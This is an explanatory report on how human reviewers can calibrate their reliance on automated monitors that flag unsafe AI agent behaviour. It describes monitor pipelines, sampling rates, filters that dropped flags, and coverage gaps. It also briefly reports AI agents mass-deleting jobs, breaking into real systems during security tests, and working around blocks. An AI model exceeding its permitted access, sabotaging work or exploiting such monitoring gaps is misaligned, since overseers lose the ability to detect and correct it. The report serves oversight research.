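# Calibrating human reliance on automated monitors that flag unsafe AI behaviour

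## What a reviewer of an AI monitor's flags does

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as writing and running code, searching through files and starting jobs on a company's computers. The companies that build the most capable agents also use them in large numbers for their own research and engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. An agent may delete something it should have left alone or work around a restriction. Safety researchers worry most that an agent will sabotage the work it was given.

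There are too many agents for any staff to read everything they do, so developers have a monitor read it first. A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that scores how suspicious an agent's actions or reasoning are. If the score is high enough, the monitor flags the case. A human reviewer then examines the case and either dismisses it or escalates it for investigation or a response.

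Even with a good monitor, a reviewer can fail by dismissing correct flags or by trusting the monitor when it is wrong or has raised no flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed as false positives some correct flags on training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. The flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those flags were about training tasks, not an agent's conduct at work, but the reviewer's job was much the same.

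Companies' reports on their own review pipelines are direct evidence about people who check AI agents. Researchers developed the terms for describing those people earlier, by studying pilots, ships' crews and factory operators.

### From an agent's action to a reviewer's decision

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. The company published it in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers but used heavily in-house. The document also mentions that Mythos Preview twice deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster, apparently by accident.

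The deletions left a transcript, a record of what the agent read, its reasoning, what it ran and the results. Two monitors read these transcripts, both built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's output, including the reasoning it writes before acting. It covers all output from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that turns a language model into an agent) and 5% of the output elsewhere that shows signs of tool use.

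The other monitor also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and earlier material available to the agent. It checks 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, much smaller samples of other traffic, and everything the output-only monitor has flagged. Because most transcripts contain many actions, the 25% sample covers the majority of prompts from those scaffolds.

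A monitor gives what it reads a suspicion score, or a verdict that amounts to one, and raises a flag when the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. A lower threshold flags more of the unsafe cases, but also more of the safe ones. In April the output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the monitor that also reads prompts flagged 1%. An earlier version of the second monitor, which did not reason in writing before giving its verdict, had flagged 0.3%, so that one design change roughly tripled its flags. Both job deletions drew flags.

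Reviewers do not see the second stage, in which filters remove common kinds of false positive and a summarising tool condenses what is left so that the most concerning actions appear at the top. The monitor that reads prompts flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 exchanges, and this stage removes 95% of those flags, leaving about 50.

The second stage filtered out the two flags about job deletions, so nobody received them. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that this stage concentrates on a short list of routes to serious harm, such as agents planting hidden weaknesses in code, and the list does not include accidental mass deletion. The company would still have liked the pipeline to surface them.

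The flags that get through go to researchers in AI control, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The researchers receive about 30 summaries a week from the prompt-reading monitor and read on the order of 50 trajectories a week across the whole pipeline. If one of them finds something strange, it goes onto the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. A major problem may get its own task force, while a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm is less likely to be investigated at all. The response can include undoing the damage, searching for similar actions, patching security or the monitors, and changing how the company trains later models.

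Anthropic had not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model (one that pursues ends its developer did not intend) or find effective fixes. It expected them to catch blatant cases but said they might miss subtler ones, where the evidence is ambiguous. This gap matters because people make most of the decisions at this stage of the pipeline.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. A commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also gives about 50 a week. If the 95% filter from April applied to all of those flags, 5,000 would remain, and the summarising tool would choose the 1% of them that people read. This is only an illustration, because the 95% describes one monitor at one time. The flag rates are not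 directly comparable either, because the newer figure is one or two flags per thousand transcripts, while the April rates are shares of monitored traffic.

Still, the exercise supports the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) to translate a monitor's rates into the number of cases a person should expect in the queue. A rate of one per cent sounds small, but it can produce many cases when traffic is heavy.

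Like Anthropic, OpenAI leaves most of the reading to automated monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories received further review, and the company lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

### Review before an action runs and review afterwards

In the April pipeline, monitors and people judge actions only after they have run. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses the term "offline monitoring" for this arrangement.

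The response time has three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from review to a remedy. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate them with an incident at OpenAI. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after review began. Anthropic's offline reviews are slower, and almost always take place within a week of the transcript. That may be tolerable where the damage can be undone, but Anthropic calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions.

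A monitor can also stop an action before a person reviews it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic then built a classifier, a monitor that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, for its own test environments. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of the environment, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

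Code review is an older version of the same idea. At Anthropic, both people and a Claude model check proposed changes before they enter the shared codebases. Approval prompts, which require a coding tool's user to allow each action, are another example. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which stops or corrects a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, which looks across many cases to retrain or redesign the system. A reviewer who reads last week's transcripts is mostly doing systemic oversight.

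The consequences of a reviewer's mistake depend on whether the review happens before or after the action takes effect. When the monitor has blocked an action, wrongly overruling the block lets the harmful action go ahead, and wrongly upholding it delays legitimate work, perhaps while a colleague waits. In offline review, the action has already had its effect, so wrongly dismissing a flag leaves the damage in place and the cause unexplored, while wrongly escalating one uses up investigators' time.

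Most blocking monitors stop only the individual action, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and the agent can keep looking for a way around the block. So a reviewer who receives an alert about a blocked command has to judge both the command and what the agent was trying to do over the whole run.

### Four outcomes and the errors they allow

A monitor either flags a case or does not, and the case is either unsafe or safe. The four combinations have standard names, and in each one the reviewer can make one kind of error.

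| Monitor's output | The case is really | Outcome | Reviewer's possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Unsafe | Hit | Dismissing the flag |
| Flag | Safe | False alarm | Escalating the case |
| Silence | Unsafe | Miss | Leaving the case unchecked |
| Silence | Safe | Correct silence | Spending time on a check that finds nothing |

The reviewer sees only whether the monitor flagged a case, not whether the case is unsafe. If the monitor flags a case, the reviewer can err by dismissing a correct flag or escalating a false one. If the monitor doesn't flag a case, the reviewer can err by leaving an unsafe case alone or needlessly searching a safe one.

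The monitor's hit rate is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on the other three rates. A reviewer also has a hit rate, the share of unsafe cases they escalate, and a false alarm rate, the share of safe cases they escalate. Even if a reviewer escalates every unsafe case they receive, the pipeline can still miss most unsafe cases because the monitor didn't flag them.

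"Silence" here means that the monitor read a case and did not flag it. Many cases go unnoticed for other reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage separately from accuracy, since a monitor can catch misbehaviour only in the traffic it covers. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

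*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a smaller case at the company. An agent working for an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out from the missing jobs. In the two April deletions, the monitor worked, but the filter discarded its result. In both kinds of case, the reviewer sees the same empty queue as when the monitor has checked the activity and correctly flagged nothing.

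### Relying on a monitor and trusting it

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In flag review, misuse means escalating a false alarm only because the monitor flagged it, or failing to check for unsafe behaviour the monitor missed, while disuse means dismissing a correct flag.

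The terms misuse and disuse do not distinguish between responding to an alarm and responding to its absence. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, drew that distinction. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) led Meyer to suggest that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer developed them as two forms of response in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

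A cockpit light can warn a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who acts when the light comes on is complying. A pilot who doesn't check for ice because the light is off is relying, in Meyer's sense. Since "reliance" ordinarily covers both habits, this report calls the second "trust in silence" and uses "reliance" for acting on either kind of output from the monitor. A reviewer can have one habit without the other, for example by repeatedly dismissing flags but never opening a case that the monitor passed.

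Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two reasons people err. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so repeating the machine's errors. It can occur when a reviewer escalates a flag without checking the transcript, or when the monitor raises no flag and the reviewer takes that as enough. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when the same advice, or worse, would have been acceptable from a person. A dismissed flag doesn't prove aversion, because the reviewer may have read the transcript carefully and misjudged it.

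All of these terms describe what people do or why they do it, but Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour. They link the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from using a machine they trust. They may have no time to engage it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine.

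A researcher who reads 50 trajectories a week and has a very low opinion of the monitor still leaves unread nearly every case that it doesn't flag. Another who thinks highly of the monitor may open every transcript in the queue because the procedure requires it. Judging by a trust questionnaire, one would wrongly expect the first researcher to rely on the monitor less than the second. Distinguishing trust from reliance also matters for choosing a remedy. Evidence of the monitor's record might help if reviewers dismiss correct flags because they doubt the monitor, but it won't if they dismiss them because the queue is too long.

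Calibration can likewise describe either a reviewer's trust in a monitor or the act of relying on it. For Lee and See, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also require good resolution, which means that trust closely follows differences in capability. If a monitor is good at flagging stolen passwords but poor at flagging subtly falsified research, a reviewer who has the same moderate confidence in both kinds of flag has poor resolution.

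Calibrated reliance means following the monitor in exactly the cases where doing so has the better expected outcome. A reviewer may be fairly sure that a flag is false and still be right to investigate it, if the flag is for an agent copying a model's weights (the files that make up the model) out of the company. Likewise, leaving a case the monitor didn't flag unread can be the right decision even if the case later turns out to have been unsafe.

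## Working out how far to trust a flag and a silence

Whether to follow a monitor depends on how likely the case is to be unsafe and how bad each kind of mistake would be. This calculation is the same for a monitor of AI agents as for a medical screening test. Experiments on how well people choose when to follow a machine apply less directly to AI monitors, because participants judged things like hotel reviews, used-car prices and skin lesions.

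### How often a flag is correct

A hypothetical monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% reads 100,000 transcripts, 10 of which are unsafe. It flags nine of the unsafe transcripts and 1% of the 99,990 safe ones, or about 1,000. The reviewer gets about 1,009 flags, of which nine are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. The monitor is silent on about 99,000 transcripts, one of which is unsafe.

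Most of the flags are false because there are almost 10,000 safe transcripts for every unsafe one, so even a small error rate on safe transcripts produces far more flags than there are unsafe transcripts to find. If h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

positive predictive value = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Here hb is the share of all transcripts that are both unsafe and flagged, and f(1 − b) is the share that are safe and flagged. Replacing h with 1 − h and f with 1 − f gives the probability that a transcript is unsafe when the monitor did not flag it.

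The same calculation is easier with odds. Before the monitor reads a transcript, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 90 times as likely on an unsafe transcript as on a safe one (90% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, giving about 1 to 111. A silence multiplies the odds by about a tenth (10% divided by 99%). Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. A flag from this monitor is strong evidence, but unsafe transcripts are so rare that 99 in 100 flags are still wrong.

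The base rate matters a great deal, as the same monitor shows in three different settings:

| Unsafe per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Unsafe cases among silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 1 in 9,900 |

Improving the hit rate does little to make flags more trustworthy. With 10 unsafe transcripts, a perfect hit rate would raise the positive predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. For silences, the hit rate matters more than the false alarm rate.

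A hit rate is also an average over different kinds of misconduct. Suppose the monitor catches only 10% of cases in which an agent falsifies research results. Its silence then multiplies the odds of falsification by 0.91, which barely lowers them. If no monitor read a transcript, its overall risk of misconduct stays at the base rate of 1 in 10,000, about ten times the risk for a transcript that the monitor read and passed.

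Anthropic faced a much lower base rate when it searched its records for more cases like those of July 2026, in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the size of the search. Anthropic says a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar severity. If Claude missed nothing, one flag in 2.3 million pointed to a serious incident. Flags that are so rarely right are practical only if a second model, rather than a team of people, reviews them.

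### When a flag is worth investigating

Let p be the probability that a case is unsafe. A needless investigation costs F. Ignoring a real case costs L, meaning the extra loss compared with investigating it. The expected cost of investigating is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of ignoring the case is pL, so investigating is the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + L)

If L is 1,000 times F, the threshold for investigating a flag is a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is right, or about 0.1%. A flag from the hypothetical monitor has a 0.9% chance of being right, about nine times the threshold, so it is worth investigating even though about 99 in 100 such flags are wrong. Investigating all 1,009 flags wastes about 1,000F, while ignoring them all loses 9,000F.

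The silences are about a hundred times below the bar. Checking all of them would cost 99,000F to prevent a loss of 1,000F.

These results are only as accurate as their inputs. If one transcript in 100,000 were unsafe instead of ten, a flag would be correct 0.09% of the time, just short of the bar. A team could easily misjudge the base rate of a rare kind of misconduct by a factor of ten.

L also depends on what an investigation could still achieve. In offline review, L covers only the damage that people could still undo or prevent from happening again. If investigators would find the problem only half the time, L halves.

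F differs between steps. Opening a transcript may take a few minutes, while escalating it may take an investigator a day. If F is ten times as large for escalating as for reading, the bar for escalating is about 1%, while the bar for reading remains 0.1%. A reviewer can therefore be right to dismiss a flag after reading the transcript, even if the probability of a real problem is still high enough to have justified opening it.

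A reviewer who follows this rule will investigate about 1,000 false flags to find nine real cases. Judged by results alone, those 1,000 investigations look like errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of judgement "outcome-graded", because it counts following an AI as appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right. The paper favours "strategy-graded" reliance, which means deferring to the AI when its expected performance is better than one's own. When the two kinds of error have very different costs, reviewers need to compare expected costs rather than expected accuracy. The objection to outcome grading still applies, because a manager who counted every investigated false flag as a mistake would be penalising reviewers for sound decisions.

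People may well respond less carefully after hundreds of false alarms, which affects how well they follow the rule but not which flags are worth investigating.

### What a filter throws away

Suppose a filter like the one that discarded Anthropic's two job-deletion flags screens the hypothetical monitor's flags before the reviewer sees them. It drops 95% of the false flags and 20% of the correct ones.

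On average, 7.2 correct flags and 50 false ones get through. The reviewer now has about 57 flags to read instead of 1,009, and 13% of the 57 are correct.

On average, 1.8 of the roughly 952 discarded flags are correct. That is 0.19%, nearly twice the 0.1% bar. Under the assumptions above, investigating them all would waste 950F and save 1,800F. A team should therefore ignore the flags the filter drops only if it lacks the time to investigate them. If it can read just 57 flags, it should read the ones most likely to be correct.

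The rule can account for this if F, the loss from a needless reading, includes the value of what the reviewer would otherwise have done with the time. Once that raises F to about 1.9 times its original value, dropping the pile becomes the right choice. A team that discards flags is therefore making a claim about its workload. It can check that claim, which may stop being true if the team hires more reviewers or the flags become quicker to read.

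The filter also makes an empty queue less reassuring. The monitor catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and the filter keeps 80% of those, so the pipeline's hit rate is 72%. On average, 2.8 unsafe transcripts never reach the reviewer, compared with one without the filter. Anyone who uses the monitor's hit rate alone to estimate the number missed will underestimate it almost threefold.

### Adding the reviewer's own evidence

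Reading the transcript gives the reviewer more evidence, which they should use to update the probability as they did with the flag. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of unsafe transcripts and 5% of safe ones suspicious. Finding a transcript suspicious then multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 16 (80% over 5%), and finding it fine multiplies them by 0.21 (20% over 95%).

For a flag that has survived the filter, the starting probability that the transcript is unsafe is 13%. If the reviewer finds the transcript suspicious, the probability rises to about 70%. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, it falls to about 3%, which is still above the 1% bar for escalating, so a general impression that the transcript looks fine is not enough to dismiss the flag. It would be enough only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 7% of unsafe transcripts.

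A specific finding can be much stronger evidence that a flagged transcript is safe. If the monitor flagged an agent for deleting files, the reviewer might find a message in which the user asked for exactly those files to be deleted. Such a message is probably hundreds of times more common in safe transcripts than in unsafe ones, so the reviewer can confidently dismiss the flag. When reviewers record why they dismissed a flag, "found the user's instruction" is therefore more useful than "seems benign".

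Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, which may not be true. If the same odd-looking command triggered the flag and made the reviewer suspicious, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice. Conversely, a cleverly disguised action can get past both.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that people and AI systems find the same cases hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including medical diagnosis and spotting deepfakes, and worked out what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the AI and a first person. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. A reviewer's agreement with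 a monitor may therefore be weaker evidence than the simple multiplication implies, especially on difficult cases.

### Right on average and wrong case by case

A reviewer whose trust in a monitor is right on average can still make poor decisions by trusting every kind of flag equally. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. Suppose that 100 of the 1,009 unfiltered flags are about agents looking for passwords, and eight of those are correct. The other 909 are about deleted files, and one of those is correct. A reviewer who believes that any flag has a 0.9% chance of being correct is right on average. But if the reviewer escalates only flags with at least a 1% chance of being correct, they will dismiss them all, including the password flags, which are correct 8% of the time.

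An average can also improve without people getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, with an explanation for each.

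People who saw more than the AI's overall verdict got 66.9% of decisions right, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. The gain came from agreeing with the AI more often. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). The AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher still by accepting every verdict without looking at the cars.

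The same change might be harmful for a reviewer of AI agents. The car experiment counted every error equally, but dismissing one more sabotage attempt could do far more harm than several needless investigations.

Information that differs between cases helps a reviewer judge each one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) kept an AI adviser's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When this was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants scored 67% after advice. When it was 99%, they scored 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the result fits the arithmetic. Unlike the monitor's average record, a suspicion score that tends to be higher on real cases gives a reviewer a reason to treat two flags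 differently.

### Measuring how a reviewer follows the monitor

Final accuracy is the most common objective measure in this research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 16 of them reported final accuracy. As the car experiment shows, accuracy can't distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree.

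Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each transcript as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer's mind. Unsafe transcripts produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer escalates when the suspicion passes a certain point. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, describes where the reviewer draws the line. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment comparing forms of AI assistance, gives the standard formulas:

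d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. The reviewer who finds 80% of unsafe transcripts suspicious and 5% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.4. A reviewer with a positive c tends to dismiss and one with a negative c tends to escalate, and neither tendency is a fault in itself. Gaube and colleagues, who also describe oversight as signal detection, point out that prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how people interpret what they see. When missing a real case would be very harmful, c should be low.

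The same formulas can describe how someone takes advice. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. In the car experiment, d′ rose only slightly, from about 0.3 to 0.4, while c fell from about −0.3 to −0.6, which means people had mostly become more willing to agree with the advice.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants answer, see the AI's advice and then keep or change their answer. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both.

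Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance mean little unless they are read together. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. The researchers took the first figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to correct advice 29.6% of the time, which is close to what they would have done by changing their minds at random. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, with little change in relative self-reliance (69.5%).

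Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in their ten datasets. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how far a person's performance falls short of that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

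A hypothetical example shows how the measures differ. Three reviewers each disagree with a monitor on 60 test cases. For each reviewer, the monitor is right in 40 of these cases and the reviewer's first answer is right in the other 20.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the monitor when it is right (of 40) | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Keeps own answer when the monitor is wrong (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 2 |
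| Correct final answers (of 60) | 48 | 32 | 38 |
| Follows the monitor overall | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity in taking advice (d′) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion in taking advice (c) | 0 | −0.25 | −1.3 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 8 | 24 | 8 |

A and B follow the monitor equally often, so a measure of agreement would rate them the same, even though A picks the right cases much more often. C can't tell good advice from bad any better than B can, but gets more answers right by nearly always following a monitor that is usually right. Following it every time would have given 40 correct answers, more than either B or C got.

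Both losses are calculated from the best score each reviewer could have achieved, given how often they followed the monitor. A followed it 36 times, so A had to reject at least four of its 40 correct answers and could get at most 56 answers right. Those four rejected answers are A's reliance loss. A got 48 right, eight fewer than the maximum of 56, and those eight are A's discrimination loss.

C has the same discrimination loss as A despite a d′ of zero, because someone who follows the monitor 54 times out of 60 has few chances to choose badly. A low discrimination loss is therefore a good sign only if the reliance loss is also low.

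This distinction can change what a team tries to fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but nearly all their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem, which was that they couldn't tell when it was likely to be wrong.

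### What a review team needs before it can use these measures

All of these measures require known correct answers, which are scarce in flag review. Investigators may eventually establish the truth about an escalated case, but they may never do so if a reviewer dismisses a correct flag or the monitor doesn't flag the case. A team's records are therefore most complete for decisions to escalate, which least need checking. Planted cases can supply some of the missing answers.

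Incidents that staff notice independently are a partial check on the monitor. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but the cases employees notice are probably the conspicuous ones, and the monitor may catch those much more often than subtle misconduct. Many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts it raised over five months came from deliberate tests. A share of correct flags that includes tests would be a poor guide to ordinary traffic, where misconduct is less common.

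Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A monitor might flag the right transcript for the wrong reason, or describe a real but trivial breach as sabotage. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as a correct flag.

To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, a team also needs the reviewer's first judgement, made before seeing the monitor's. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step arrangement in 20 of their 22 studies. It is unusual in flag review, where reviewers open a case because it was flagged. Without a first judgement, a team can still count how often reviewers escalate correct flags and dismiss false ones, but it can't tell whether the monitor changed anyone's mind. Guo and colleagues' method requires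 both the first judgement and a value for each outcome, which in flag review means putting numbers on F and L.

If the team is measuring how well reviewers tell unsafe cases from safe ones, sensitivity and the criterion can be calculated from the final decisions alone, but they need enough cases of both kinds. A reviewer who escalates every unsafe case in a small set has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it when measuring how well people recognised AI teammates. With this correction, a reviewer who catches 10 out of 10 unsafe cases has a hit rate of 95%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 has a hit rate of 99.5%. At the same false alarm rate, the second reviewer's d′ is about 0.9 higher, although neither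 missed an unsafe case. Two reviewers' scores are therefore comparable only if they judged similar numbers of cases.

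## Why reviewers dismiss correct flags after false alarms

People who have heard many false alarms tend to answer the next alarm slowly or not at all, even when it is real. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). It is a concern in flag review because a monitor with a low positive predictive value can send a reviewer a hundred false flags for each correct one.

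Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, hospitals and air traffic control. The only direct evidence here is a disclosure by Anthropic about flags on training environments.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. For instance, when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

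The majority's habit is called probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes it as a general human tendency to choose each option in proportion to its chance of reward, even though this lowers the total reward.

Matching does badly if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If a share p of alarms is true and someone answers a random share p of them, they are right p² + (1 − p)² of the time. When p is 25%, they are right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm.

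Matching is much worse when misses do more harm. If F is again the loss from a needless investigation and L the loss from ignoring a real case, the average loss per flag from matching is p(1 − p)(F + L).

A reviewer who matches investigates nine randomly chosen flags out of the hypothetical monitor's 1,009 and has about a 92% chance of missing all nine real cases. With L at 1,000F, the expected loss is about 8,930F, compared with 9,000F for ignoring every flag and 1,000F for investigating them all.

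The cost of matching divided by the cost of investigating every flag, (1 − p)F, is p(F + L)/F. This ratio equals the probability that a flag is correct divided by the bar for investigating it. The further a flag is above the bar, the more matching costs relative to investigating every flag. Below the bar, ignoring every flag costs the least, so matching is never the best of these policies.

False alarms can also delay a response without preventing it. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people did a tracking task and responded to warnings, with bonuses and penalties for accurate tracking and quick responses. They responded quickly when a large share of the warnings were true, and even when only 39% were, but mostly slowly when 25% were.

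Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to optimal for the payoffs in the experiment. Slow responses are therefore not always a lapse. If a company praises reviewers for clearing the queue and nobody learns about the cases they missed, a reviewer who skims is responding sensibly to their own incentives, which may be very different from the company's.

### What changes when people can check the alarm

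A reviewer can check an AI flag by reading the transcript, so they don't have to choose at random. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how much the chance to check matters. In them, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group, and the researchers told participants the true figures.

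In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. Of the 35 whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A right decision earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so participants could score well by ignoring alarms that were usually false.

The second experiment added a check that always revealed the truth but took about eight seconds, during which participants could not order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking left less time for ordering supplies, and groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less placed about 61 correct orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

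Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task led the group whose alarms were correct 10% of the time to ignore most of them. Three of the 12 participants in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were correct, checking remained the most common response.

This suggests that a review team should worry about workload at least as much as about the share of false flags. But the students in the experiments worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, and each check gave them a clear answer within seconds. Reading a transcript can take much longer and leave the reviewer unsure, and fewer than 10% of the flags may be correct. The students might not have stayed as diligent after months of work under those conditions.

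### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff work with unreliable alarms for years. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. A single patient's devices can produce several hundred signals a day. Staff can become desensitised to them, a condition clinicians call alarm fatigue, and may then turn an alarm down or off.

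The alert describes a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury. Alarms went off when his heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

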